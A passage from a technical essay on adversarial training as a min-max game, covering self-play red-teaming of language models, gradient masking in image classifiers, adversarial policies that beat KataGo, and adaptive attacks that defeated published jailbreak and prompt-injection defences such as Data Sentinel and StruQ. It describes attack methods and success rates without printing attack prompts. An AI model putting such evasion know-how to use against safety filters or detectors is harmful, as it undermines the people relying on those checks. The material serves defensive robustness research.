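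A developer who trained a table of probabilities could therefore rely on local tests. But networks don't take small steps in this sense. If a network now sends p once in a million prompts, it must make p 10,000 times more likely in order to imitate, even 1% of the time, an attacker that always sends p.

### Rare prompts

A language model turns scores, called logits, into probabilities with a function called the softmax. In the simplest case each prompt p has its own logit θ_p, and

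y(p) = exp(θ_p) / Σ exp(θ_q),

where the sum runs over all prompts q. The slope of the harm in the logit of p is then

∂f/∂θ_p = y(p) · [f(x,p) − f(x,y)].

The bracket is what the attacker would gain by switching from its usual prompts to p. The slope is this gain multiplied by y(p), the probability the attacker already gives p. If p would do harm of 1, the usual prompts do 0, and y(p) is 10⁻⁶, the slope is only 10⁻⁶. Shifting probability directly from the usual prompts to p would raise the harm at a rate of 1.

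If each prompt has its own logit, the slope never reaches exactly zero, so the attacker is only almost stationary. If prompts share weights, as they do in a network, the attacker can be at a true local maximum. Suppose three prompts cause harms of 0, 0.1 and 1, and a single weight t sets their logits to 0, −t² and −(t − 10)². Near t = 0, the third prompt has almost no probability, and the expected harm peaks at 0.05 because moving t slightly in either direction makes the second prompt less likely without making the third noticeably more likely. At t = 10, the expected harm is 0.5, and an attacker who types the third prompt directly causes a harm of 1.

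Training also has to find the rare prompt, because it estimates slopes from samples. If each attack has a one-in-a-million chance of being p, then 100,000 attacks include it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. Liu and colleagues draw 26,000 seeds, process each once and give the attacker half of them to rewrite. That makes about 13,000 attacks, for which the chance is about 1.3%. If p does turn up, the update can make it much more likely at once. The tiny average slope comes from combining a few such cases with the many runs that never see p.

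Any one long prompt has a probability far below 10⁻⁶, so the figure is best read as the combined probability of a family of prompts that exploit the same weakness. Liu and colleagues sampled about 250 attacks from late in training and sorted them by main tactic, using a published list of 35. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context, for 86% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The self-play attacker's attacks were as varied as an even split among 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker. Self-play clearly widened the search, but most of the 35 tactics remained rare.

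The KL penalty still applies after the attacker has found p. An attacker that puts all its probability on a prompt, or a family of prompts, with total probability 10⁻⁶ under the reference model has a KL divergence of ln(10⁶), or 13.8 nats, from that model.

| System | β | Cost of moving wholly to p |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| MAGIC | 0 | 0 |
| AdvGame | 0.1 | 1.38 |

If the switch raises the attacker's reward by 1, that gain still exceeds the penalty for switching in Self-RedTeam, and MAGIC has no such penalty. In those systems the main obstacle is finding the prompt. In AdvGame the penalty for the full switch exceeds the gain, and by the formula for the best policy, even a perfectly trained attacker would send p only about 2% of the time. A real attacker who learns of p faces no such penalty and can send it every time.

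The defender also learns little from rare prompts, since its slope for replies to p contains the same factor y(p). If the attacker never sends p, the defender's reply to p depends on how well its training on other prompts generalizes. Shared weights can help, because learning to refuse one disguised request may teach the model to refuse others, but this has to be tested experimentally.

### What the trained models achieved

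All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The table gives percentages before and after training. WildJailbreak, HarmBench and WildGuardTest are collections of harmful requests, here disguised to get past a model's safeguards. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the defender's replies.

| Test on Qwen2.5-7B | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
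|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 69.6 → 8.5 |
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 31.6 → 4.7 |
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 36.5 → 2.3 | 38.6 → 1.2 |
| Successful attacks, PAIR | 30.5 → 18.5 | 44.4 → 25.3 | 45.0 → 7.2 |
| Answers to harmless requests that look harmful | 99.2 → 97.9 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 100.0 → 94.4 |

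The columns are not directly comparable because the groups used different judges, as the differing "before" figures show. But the two later groups also tested Self-RedTeam's published Qwen model with their own judges. It let through 44.2% of the WildJailbreak attacks when Wen and colleagues tested it and 41.1% when Paulus and colleagues did, so both groups' systems did better than Self-RedTeam's on this benchmark.

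Larger and different models also improved. On WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 37.2% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and MAGIC cut it from 58.3% to 7.6%. For Meta's Llama3.1-8B, which is similar in size to the smaller Qwen, AdvGame cut it from 58.6% to 6.4%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this drop to an attacker too weak to write enough deceptive harmless prompts.

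Ablations give mixed evidence on whether the improvement comes from the game. In AdvGame, using an attacker that didn't learn to attack better raised the attack success rate from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. Two other changes had larger effects on WildJailbreak. Generating training data without averaging the weights over time raised the rate to 49.5%, and using a judge that scored outputs one at a time raised it to 30.8%. In MAGIC, freezing the attacker lowered the WildJailbreak rate from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the defender then refused more harmless requests. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 48.9% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 56.6% against a defender trained on fixed attacks, while the two were level on HarmBench.

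The effect of sharing weights is harder to isolate because the closest comparison changes several things at once. It is a variant of AdvGame that scores outputs individually and uses a similar training method to Self-RedTeam, but with two separate networks and rewards that are not zero-sum. On Qwen2.5-7B, the variant did better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak (22.3% against 41.1%, where lower is better). It did worse against GCG (32.9% against 23.4%), an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string to add to the request.

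### Whether training reached an equilibrium

Theorem 1 gives a way to test whether a Self-RedTeam run has reached a Nash equilibrium of the idealised game. At such an equilibrium, a defender that always gives the same reply to the same prompt would not reply unsafely to any prompt. After training, Qwen2.5-7B still replied harmfully to nearly half of the disguised WildJailbreak requests. Liu and colleagues scored these replies with WildGuard, the same judge as in training, and the prompts are the kind of readable rewrites that they ask the attacker to produce. The evaluation used the model's most likely replies, whereas training sampled them at random, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a high rate. The run had almost certainly not reached the equilibrium in the theorem, even though the defender was winning nearly every exchange with its own attacker. Training ended after 200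 steps, whether or not either player could still improve.

Wen and colleagues come closer to testing for an equilibrium directly. They saved attackers and defenders at several stages of training and played them against each other on 320 HarmBench requests. The attackers improved early on, the defenders caught up, and the results then stabilised, which they describe as reaching an equilibrium. This test can show whether a defender has lost its resistance to earlier attackers. But because all the attackers come from the same training run, it can't reveal a strong attack that the run never produced.

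PAIR and GCG search for new attacks against the frozen defender, so they are a better check. Against MAGIC's 7-billion-parameter Qwen, PAIR succeeded on 25.3% of requests, GCG on 11.3%, and AutoDAN-Turbo, a more elaborate method, on 54.7%. GPT-4o judged these attacks, while Qwen3Guard had judged the training, so some of the successes may reflect disagreement between the judges. At the theorem's equilibrium, though, the training judge would rate every reply safe.

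For AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues report learning curves and stop each run after 48 hours or 1,000 steps. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR, which writes readable prompts, succeeded on 7.2% of requests, and AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 11.3% when allowed ten attempts at each. GCG, whose strings are usually gibberish, succeeded on 25.3%. Nonzero success rates don't by themselves refute an equilibrium, because the KL penalty leaves some harmful replies in place. Still, GCG's higher rate fits a training attacker that stays close to readable text, and Paulus and colleagues say they deliberately left unreadable attacks out of the training game.

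## What happened when attackers searched elsewhere

Researchers have used PAIR and GCG to attack language models trained against a different attacker, and have run the same kind of experiment on image classifiers and a Go program. They freeze the trained defender x* and look for an attack that does more harm than y*, the attack from training. The new attacker may run the same search from a different starting point, use another search method, or use attacks outside the allowed set Y.

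Finding a more harmful attack inside Y proves that (x*,y*) isn't a global minimax point, but it doesn't prove that a better defender exists. In the game sin(x + y), for example, every defender has the same worst-case loss, so finding a more harmful attack on one is no reason to prefer another.

A successful new attack also does not prove that training had reached a local minimax point. None of the experiments below tested whether a small change to the defender would have helped once the attacker readjusted, and several suggest that y* was not even a local best attack.

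### Restarting the attack on images

The best evidence that a local attack can be good enough comes from Mądry and colleagues, who found local maxima with nearly equal loss all around an image. They trained with projected gradient ascent, which climbs in small steps inside the ball, and conjectured that no gradient-based attacker would find much better maxima. They also saw no benefit in restarting the climb several times during training, since each image gets a new random start each time it comes up.

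After training, the networks were attacked with more steps and more starts. The handwritten-digit network had trained against 40-step attacks from one random start, with ε = 0.3. With several starts, an image counts as correctly classified only if none of the resulting perturbations fools the network.

| Attack on the digit network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| 40 steps, 1 start (the training attack) | 93.2% |
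| 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

Starting elsewhere fooled the network on another 2.8% of the images. This small drop in accuracy is compatible with maxima of nearly equal loss. A small difference in loss can produce a larger difference in error rate if the maxima around an image all lie close to the loss at which the prediction changes, because a slightly higher maximum is then enough to cause a mistake.

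On CIFAR10, accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step training attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of the same size. The longer attack may have stayed near the training attack and increased the loss further toward the same local maximum. If so, the training attack had stopped short of that maximum on some images. This run may therefore not have reached a local minimax point, even though the defender was fairly robust.

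Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) also found, in *Fast is better than free*, that restarts add little. They attacked classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Going from one start to ten lowered accuracy from 43.46% to 43.43% for perturbations of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, and from 30.28% to 30.18% for perturbations of up to 4.

An attacker can miss an isolated maximum no matter how many times it restarts, but for very small networks a solver can compute the exact worst case. Wong and colleagues did this for a digit classifier with two convolutional layers, trained by projected gradient ascent. With perturbations of up to 0.1, the network classified 97.66% of the images correctly against gradient ascent with ten restarts, but only 96.7% in the exact worst case, so the search missed a successful attack on about 1% of the images. The solver was too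 slow to repeat the comparison at 0.3, the size used in training, or on larger networks.

Attacks outside Y did much better against the digit network of Mądry and colleagues. The network was trained against perturbations of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they were slightly larger. This doesn't count against a claim about perturbations within that limit.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

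A defender can also lower the logged harm by making the attacker's search worse. In a one-dimensional example, let t be a perturbation between −1 and 1, with the original image at t = 0, and let the loss be

h(t) = 1 − t/2 + t² + 2t³.

A single-step attack computes the slope at the original image and moves as far uphill as the rules allow. The slope at 0 is −½, so the attack moves to t = −1, where the loss is 0.5, lower than the original image's loss of 1. Small steps from the same starting point lead to t = −½, where the loss is 1.25. From any starting point above t = 1/6, small steps lead to t = 1, where the loss is 3.5.

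| Attacker | Final perturbation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One full step from the image | −1 | 0.5 |
| Small steps from the image | −½ | 1.25 |
| Small steps from a start above 1/6 | 1 | 3.5 |

If training used the single-step attack, the logged loss would be 0.5, a seventh of the worst-case loss. The single-step attack does not find even a local maximum, because the loss rises as t moves back from −1 towards 0.

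Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the gradient at the image does not help find a harmful perturbation. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found it in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, after training against a single-step attack with perturbations of up to 16 levels out of 256. They compared this model with an ordinarily trained Inception v3. All the attacks in the table stay within the same limit.

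| Attack | Error rate, ordinary training | Error rate, single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step (the training attack) | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step computed on another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then a single gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The defended network was nearly as accurate against its training attacker as on clean images. Moving the attack's starting point by a random step raised the network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Another search method computed perturbations on a different network, Inception v4, without using the defender's gradients. These perturbations also caused more errors than the training attack.

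Against this network, the random step followed by one gradient step worked better than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was a worse choice of first direction than a random one. Two gradient steps worked better against the ordinary network, where the gradient at the original image was useful.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that the single-step attack achieved 19% of a multi-step attack's loss on the ordinary network and 7% on the defended one. Perturbations computed on the defended network were weaker against other networks too. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training had therefore made the single-step attack produce weak perturbations, in addition to teaching the network to resist strong ones.

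They describe the outcome as a "degenerate global minimum". It minimises the loss from the single-step attack, which training used in place of φ, but φ itself can remain high. Even a perfect optimiser would not fix this, because it would still be minimising the single-step loss instead of φ.

### Seven defences that hid their gradients

Some developers built gradient masking into their defences, often unintentionally. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed, without offering a proof, that each defence would withstand an attacker with full access to the network.

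Seven of the nine defences relied on gradients that were missing, random, or too small or too large to use. Most of these seven changed the network or its input instead of training against an attacker, so there was no training attack y* to compare with, and the relevant comparison is with the gradient attacks their developers had used for testing. Athalye and colleagues kept each defence's original limits on the perturbation and changed only the search method. For example, they averaged random gradients over many draws, and they replaced a layer without a useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

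The new attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, and Athalye and colleagues counted it as only partly broken.

The other two defences used adversarial training without hiding their gradients. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy against attacks of 100 to 10,000 steps, close to what its developers had reported. The second defence trained on single-step attacks and on perturbations computed in advance on an earlier network. It kept only 15% accuracy, although the attack on it used perturbations half as large.

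Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attacker's search has been misled. A single-step attack does better than a multi-step one, or an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access, as happened with the defended Inception v3. Random sampling finds successful perturbations where gradient ascent finds none, or an attacker who may change the image without limit still sometimes fails. A defence that shows any of these signs has probably not been tested against a good attack. Passing all the checks doesn't rule out a better attack elsewhere.

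### The collapse of single-step training

Single-step attacks remained tempting because they require only one gradient computation for each defence step, compared with seven for a seven-step attack. Wong and colleagues trained the same small network on CIFAR10 with several versions of the attack, all with ε = 8, and then tested each trained network against a 50-step attack from ten random starts.

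| Attack used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under the 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single step of 8, starting from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Single step of 8, starting from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Single step of 10, starting from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Single step of 16, starting from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

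The new attacker in these tests used other starting points and more steps, but stayed within the perturbation ball. Adding a random start to training made a defence that had no robustness nearly as good as seven-step training. This gain disappeared with a step size of 16.

Wong and colleagues attribute both failures to the narrow range of attacks used in training. A single step from the original image changes each colour value by exactly 8 levels or not at all. A step of 16 is long enough to reach the edge of the ball from any starting point, so the changes are again 8 levels. In both cases, the network never trains on changes between 0 and 8 levels.

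The failure can be sudden. In a run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under a ten-step attack fell sharply around the 13th pass through the training images, while accuracy under the single-step attack used for training rose. Testing with only the training attack would have made the defender appear to improve. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking, which the network learns because masking easily defeats the single-step attack.

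Testing with a stronger attack during training detects the problem. Wong and colleagues ran a multi-step attack on a small batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy under it collapsed. When the training attack started from the original image, stopping early produced a network with 38.86% accuracy under the 50-step attack, but only 71.14% on clean images. They conclude that a rough attack can be good enough for training, but that evaluation needs an attack with many steps and restarts.

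The collapse still occurs despite several known remedies. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested a newer single-step method, N-FGSM, on CIFAR-100. At the largest of four perturbation sizes, the network trained with N-FGSM had 0.00% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, compared with 4.13% after ten-step training. *SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast method, still uses basic single-step training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid the collapse.

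### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) calls AutoAttack the standard benchmark and explains that training against one attack can overfit to that attack. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. Two use gradient ascent on different losses, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one searches randomly without gradients. AutoAttack therefore tries both new starting points and new search methods inside Y.

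*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones under this test.

| Images and perturbation size | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, up to 8 levels | 82–94% | 27–64% |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8 levels | 79–95% for all models shown | 16–54% |
| ImageNet, up to 4 levels | 50–84% | 26–64% |

These ranges describe the models in that comparison and are not record results. On CIFAR10, even the best model misclassified 36% of the images under attack. Smaller networks have lower accuracy under attack. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses two established training methods for comparison, which reach 50.1% and 49.4% on CIFAR10 with PreActResNet-18, the architecture Wong and colleagues used.

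Adversarial training against multi-step attacks has thus held up far better under different search methods than the defences that hid their gradients, but it still needs checking case by case. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that later work found gradient masking at some settings of TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training. AutoAttack's figures are also only upper limits on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower them.

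### A Go program that loses to weak players

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself, so its training attacker was a copy of its own network. It combines the network with a search through possible future moves, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. Every attacker in this game stays within Y, because Y includes every legal way of playing.

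In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) held KataGo's weights fixed and trained a new network from random weights to beat it. The method resembled KataGo's own training, except that the attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The main change was the starting point, though the search was also modified.

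Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. When the researchers added a rule to KataGo that prevented this mistake, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new match. They then trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

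This second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. It found a weakness in KataGo's play without becoming a strong player itself, so training KataGo against ever stronger copies of itself could easily fail to expose that weakness.

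In games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the move just before it.

Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. Against a player at such an equilibrium, an opponent who plays black and white equally often could not expect to win more than half the games. The ring attacker's win rates therefore indicate that KataGo's training ended far from equilibrium. This is not very surprising, since no known method achieves perfect play in Go. It is more telling that the attack took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

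### Training the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to train against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which it was under way. By May 2023, the ring attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits.

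In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and ran nine rounds of their own attack and defence. In each round, they trained the defender until its win rate levelled off, with 18% of its games against the previous round's frozen attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker further against the new defender.

| Defender | New attacker | Defender's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
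|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained from an early version of the ring attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Round-nine attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Trained from an early version of the ring attacker | 512 | 81% |

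After the nine rounds, the defender beat every attacker it had already faced, usually losing only a few percent of the games. But the attacker that started from an early version, and had never played any of the intermediate defenders, won 81% of its games after training with less than 5% of the computation spent on the defender.

In this table, "trained further" means that the search started from an old attacker, while the early version gave it another starting point. The difference matters for judging whether the runs had reached a local minimax point, because if an old attacker can improve steadily against a frozen defender, it was not at a local best attack on that defender. However, the further training took many steps, and Tseng and colleagues did not measure whether the harm rose throughout. KataGo's ordinary self-play, like Self-RedTeam, uses the same weights for both players, so the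 definition of a local minimax point doesn't directly apply to it.

Weak attackers also made some defenders look safe during the nine rounds. In rounds five, six and eight, the attacker did poorly against the defender it was training to beat, but the round-nine attacker beat all three defenders, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that the three defenders were no more robust than the last defender.

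Most of the reliable attacks used the same basic weakness, but varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. A human who knows how to defend against one version can handle the others about equally well, but the defender didn't generalise like this. The main exception to the use of this weakness was the attacker that won 91% of its games in December 2023, which got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

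Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots may leave training in a "local equilibrium". This fits their results, but they did not test whether the networks were at such an equilibrium.

More search and more adversarial training made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won less often as the defender searched more. Wang and colleagues think that with much more adversarial training, KataGo might take too many resources to exploit. That would be a practical form of safety even if φ stayed high.

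### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models in 2025. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to do what its developer forbids, and others to stop prompt injections. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, automated search, gradients or human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers introducing those defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

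Five of the 12 are closest to adversarial training, because their developers used attacks to tune either the model or the prompt that protects it.

| Defence | Attacks used to build it | New attacker | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Earlier jailbreaks and automated attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Earlier jailbreaks and automated attacks | Gradient search | 96% |
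| Circuit Breakers | Generated jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Generated prompt injections | Reinforcement learning | All cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Generated prompt injections | Automated search | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injections, with a minimax objective | Reinforcement learning | All cases tested |

Changing the search method raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign to 96%, from 2% on a fixed set of attacks from the same benchmark. The new attacks were outside Y if Y means the examples used in training, but inside it if Y means the kind of attack the defence was supposed to stop. If a developer trains on a list of attacks and claims protection against a whole category, the new attacks count against that claim.

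Data Sentinel, a detector that checks text for prompt injections before another model uses it, comes closest to the min-max game. Its developers tuned it against attacks designed to evade it, and they reported that it missed almost no injections, even under GCG. The reinforcement-learning attacker had to evade the detector and make the model do a task other than the user's. It succeeded in every case, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence. The minimax objective therefore did not protect the detector from another search method, though the result doesn't show whether training had stopped at a local minimax point.

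Some of the remaining defences only changed the model's instructions, and others used separate classifiers to filter its inputs. The new attackers got past two of the instruction-based defences more than 95% of the time, while fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The new attackers got past PIGuard, one of the filters, somewhat less often, 71% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 human participants, who between them succeeded in every scenario. On the subset where the researchers compared humans with automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The harm found by an automated attacker is therefore a lower limit on φ, just as it is for images. However, the human result combines many people's attempts, so it is weak evidence of what one person could do.

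The success rates also don't measure how hard the attacks were to find. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could fail at all. They checked the successes by hand, since an attacker can also exploit an automated judge's mistakes. The benchmarks differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

None of the 12 defences was trained through self-play, the method used in Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame. According to Nasr and colleagues, only training that, like self-play, optimises attacks inside the training loop has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the attacks it searches over. Self-play may therefore work better than training on a fixed list of attacks. However, the published tests of those three systems relied on generic attacks such as PAIR and GCG, and Nasr and colleagues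 argue that generic attacks with small computing budgets are not enough to establish robustness.

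## Methods that widen the guarantee

A local minimax point protects the defender only within an unknown radius of y*. To claim more, a developer needs evidence about other attacks or a proof that covers them. Any attack the developer finds gives a lower bound on φ(x), because the worst case is at least as harmful as that attack. A proof that no allowed attack exceeds some level of harm gives an upper bound, and only an upper bound can show that a defender is safe to release.

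### Restarts and best-response attackers

The simplest method is to freeze the defender, run the attack from k random starting points and keep the most harmful result. If a single start finds a better attack with probability p, then k independent starts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^k.

If each independent start of the search has probability p of finding a better attack, the chance that k starts all fail to find one is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, this chance is 37%, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4,600 starts. If k starts find nothing, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/k. This bound doesn't limit how much harm a better attack would do.

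In the constructed game from the section on guarantees, f(x,y) = x² − y² + (1 − x)y³/2 with y between −1 and 4, training stops at (0,0), although the attack y = 4 causes a harm of 16 at x = 0. Gradient ascent finds that attack from any starting y above 4/3, so a uniformly random start succeeds with probability 0.53. Ten random starts all fail about once in 2,000 tries.

In higher dimensions, p can be far smaller. If a start must fall in the correct half of the range in each of 30 coordinates, p is about one in a billion, and a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 coordinates. Restarts work well on images only if the maxima are nearly equal, as Mądry and colleagues found them to be, or if the better ones are easy to reach.

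A best-response attacker is a policy attacker trained from scratch against the frozen defender. The harm it achieves is again a lower bound on φ(x). Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that an attacker-defender pair that survives such a test has been called a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium (NE), meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

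Several training runs of a policy attacker are less independent than several random perturbations. Runs that start from the same pretrained language model all begin with almost no chance of writing a string of gibberish, and changing the random seed barely raises that chance.

Restarts can also strengthen the attacker during training. Theorem 31 of Jin and colleagues requires an attack within ε of the worst case before every defence step, so the search has to succeed thousands of times in a row. Each extra start takes as much computation as another full attack.

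### Duality gaps

The duality gap measures how far a pair is from a Nash equilibrium:

D(x,y) = φ(x) − min over x′ of f(x′,y).

The first term is the harm after the attacker's best change, and the second is the harm after the defender's best change. At a Nash equilibrium both equal f(x,y), so the gap is 0. The second term is never higher than the lowest worst-case loss of any defender, because f(x′,y) ≤ φ(x′). It follows that

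φ(x) − min φ ≤ D(x,y).

If the exact gap were 0.1, no other defender could have a worst-case loss more than 0.1 lower. But even an excellent defender can have a large gap. In the game (x − y)², the global minimax point (0,1) has a gap of 1, because the defender could reduce the loss to 0 if the attack stayed fixed. In the game sin(x + y), every pair has a gap of 2.

Calculating the exact duality gap is NP-hard, as Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*. Researchers usually estimate it by copying each player and improving the copy with gradient steps against the original opponent, which is held fixed. At a stationary pair neither copy moves, so the estimate is 0 even if the attacker is at its least harmful attack.

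To fix this, Sidheekh and colleagues shift each copy slightly at random before it starts. In the game x² + 2xy + y²/2, the shift lets the attacker move away from its minimum at (0,0), and the estimate rises as it should. At a local Nash equilibrium, however, both copies return to where they started and the estimate stays near 0. Sidheekh and colleagues want this result because they consider a local Nash equilibrium the realistic goal of GAN training, but a defender who relied on the estimate would miss the danger. At (0,0) in the constructed game, any shift smaller than 4/3 gives an estimated gap of 0, although the true gap is 16.

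Apart from sampling noise, an imperfect search can only make this estimate too low, because the attacker's copy never does more harm than the best attack and the defender's copy never does better than the best reply. A large estimate is therefore informative, but a small one may just mean that the search failed. Another approach uses the most harmful attacker saved during training instead of searching for a new one. Sidheekh and colleagues object that training may never have produced the most harmful attacker possible.

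Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021) propose another measure in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*. It uses the proximal objective f_λ of Farnia and Ozdaglar, in which the attacker may respond to a new defender but pays λ/2 times the squared distance it moves:

D_λ(x,y) = φ(x) − min over x′ of f_λ(x′,y).

(They leave out the factor of ½.) When λ = 0, the gap equals φ(x) − min φ, which is how far the defender falls short of the best one. At (0,1) in the game (x − y)², the gap falls from 1 to about 0.10 when λ = 0.1, because the best the defender can then do is move to 0.05, which reduces the harm only to 0.9025.

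In their experiments, the proximal gap tracked image quality more closely than the ordinary gap did. For a Wasserstein GAN trained on CIFAR10, the proximal gap had a correlation of 0.74 with the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary gap. They used λ = 0.1 and 20 optimisation steps for the proximal objective. They note that the calculation becomes infeasible as λ approaches 0, the value a developer would most want to use.

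When the searches are imperfect, the proximal estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true gap. A weak attack on x makes φ(x) look too small, which lowers the estimate, while a weak attack on the alternative defender x′ makes that defender look too good, which raises it.

### Pools of attackers and defenders

Double-oracle training keeps every attacker and defender it has produced. It starts with a small pool for each side and repeats four steps:

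1. Measure the harm for every pairing of a defender and an attacker from the pools.
2. Find a mixed Nash equilibrium of this small game by linear programming.
3. Find a best attack on the defenders' mixture and a best defender against the attackers' mixture, searching all of Y and X.
4. Add both to the pools, and stop if neither improves on the small game's equilibrium.

If X and Y are finite, the loop must end, because every round that doesn't end it adds a new member to at least one pool. When it ends, neither player can gain by switching to any other strategy in the full game, so the mixtures are a Nash equilibrium.

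*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extends this to continuous f on compact sets. For any tolerance ε > 0, the loop reaches an ε-equilibrium in finitely many rounds. The best responses also bound the value of the game in every round. With the sign converted, the harm from the best attack on the defenders' mixture is an upper limit, and the harm from the best reply to the attackers' mixture is a lower limit. The upper limit is also the worst-case loss of the defenders' mixture.

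The constructed game shows how the loop escapes from the pair (0,0).

| Round | Defenders in the pool | Attacks in the pool | Defender's mixture | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Always 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 4 | Always 0 | −15 | 16 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 4 | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 4 | Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In round 1 the search finds the attack y = 4. In round 2 the defender overreacts by moving to x = 1, which is best if the attacker always plays 4. Both attacks stay in the pool, so the defender must guard against both in the next equilibrium, and the loop reaches x = 0.5, the best defender in the game. (In round 4 the small game has several equilibria, and the table uses the one in which the attacker plays 4 with probability 1/32.) The distance between the limits first grows from 16 to 31. Adam and colleagues note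 that it need not shrink in every round.

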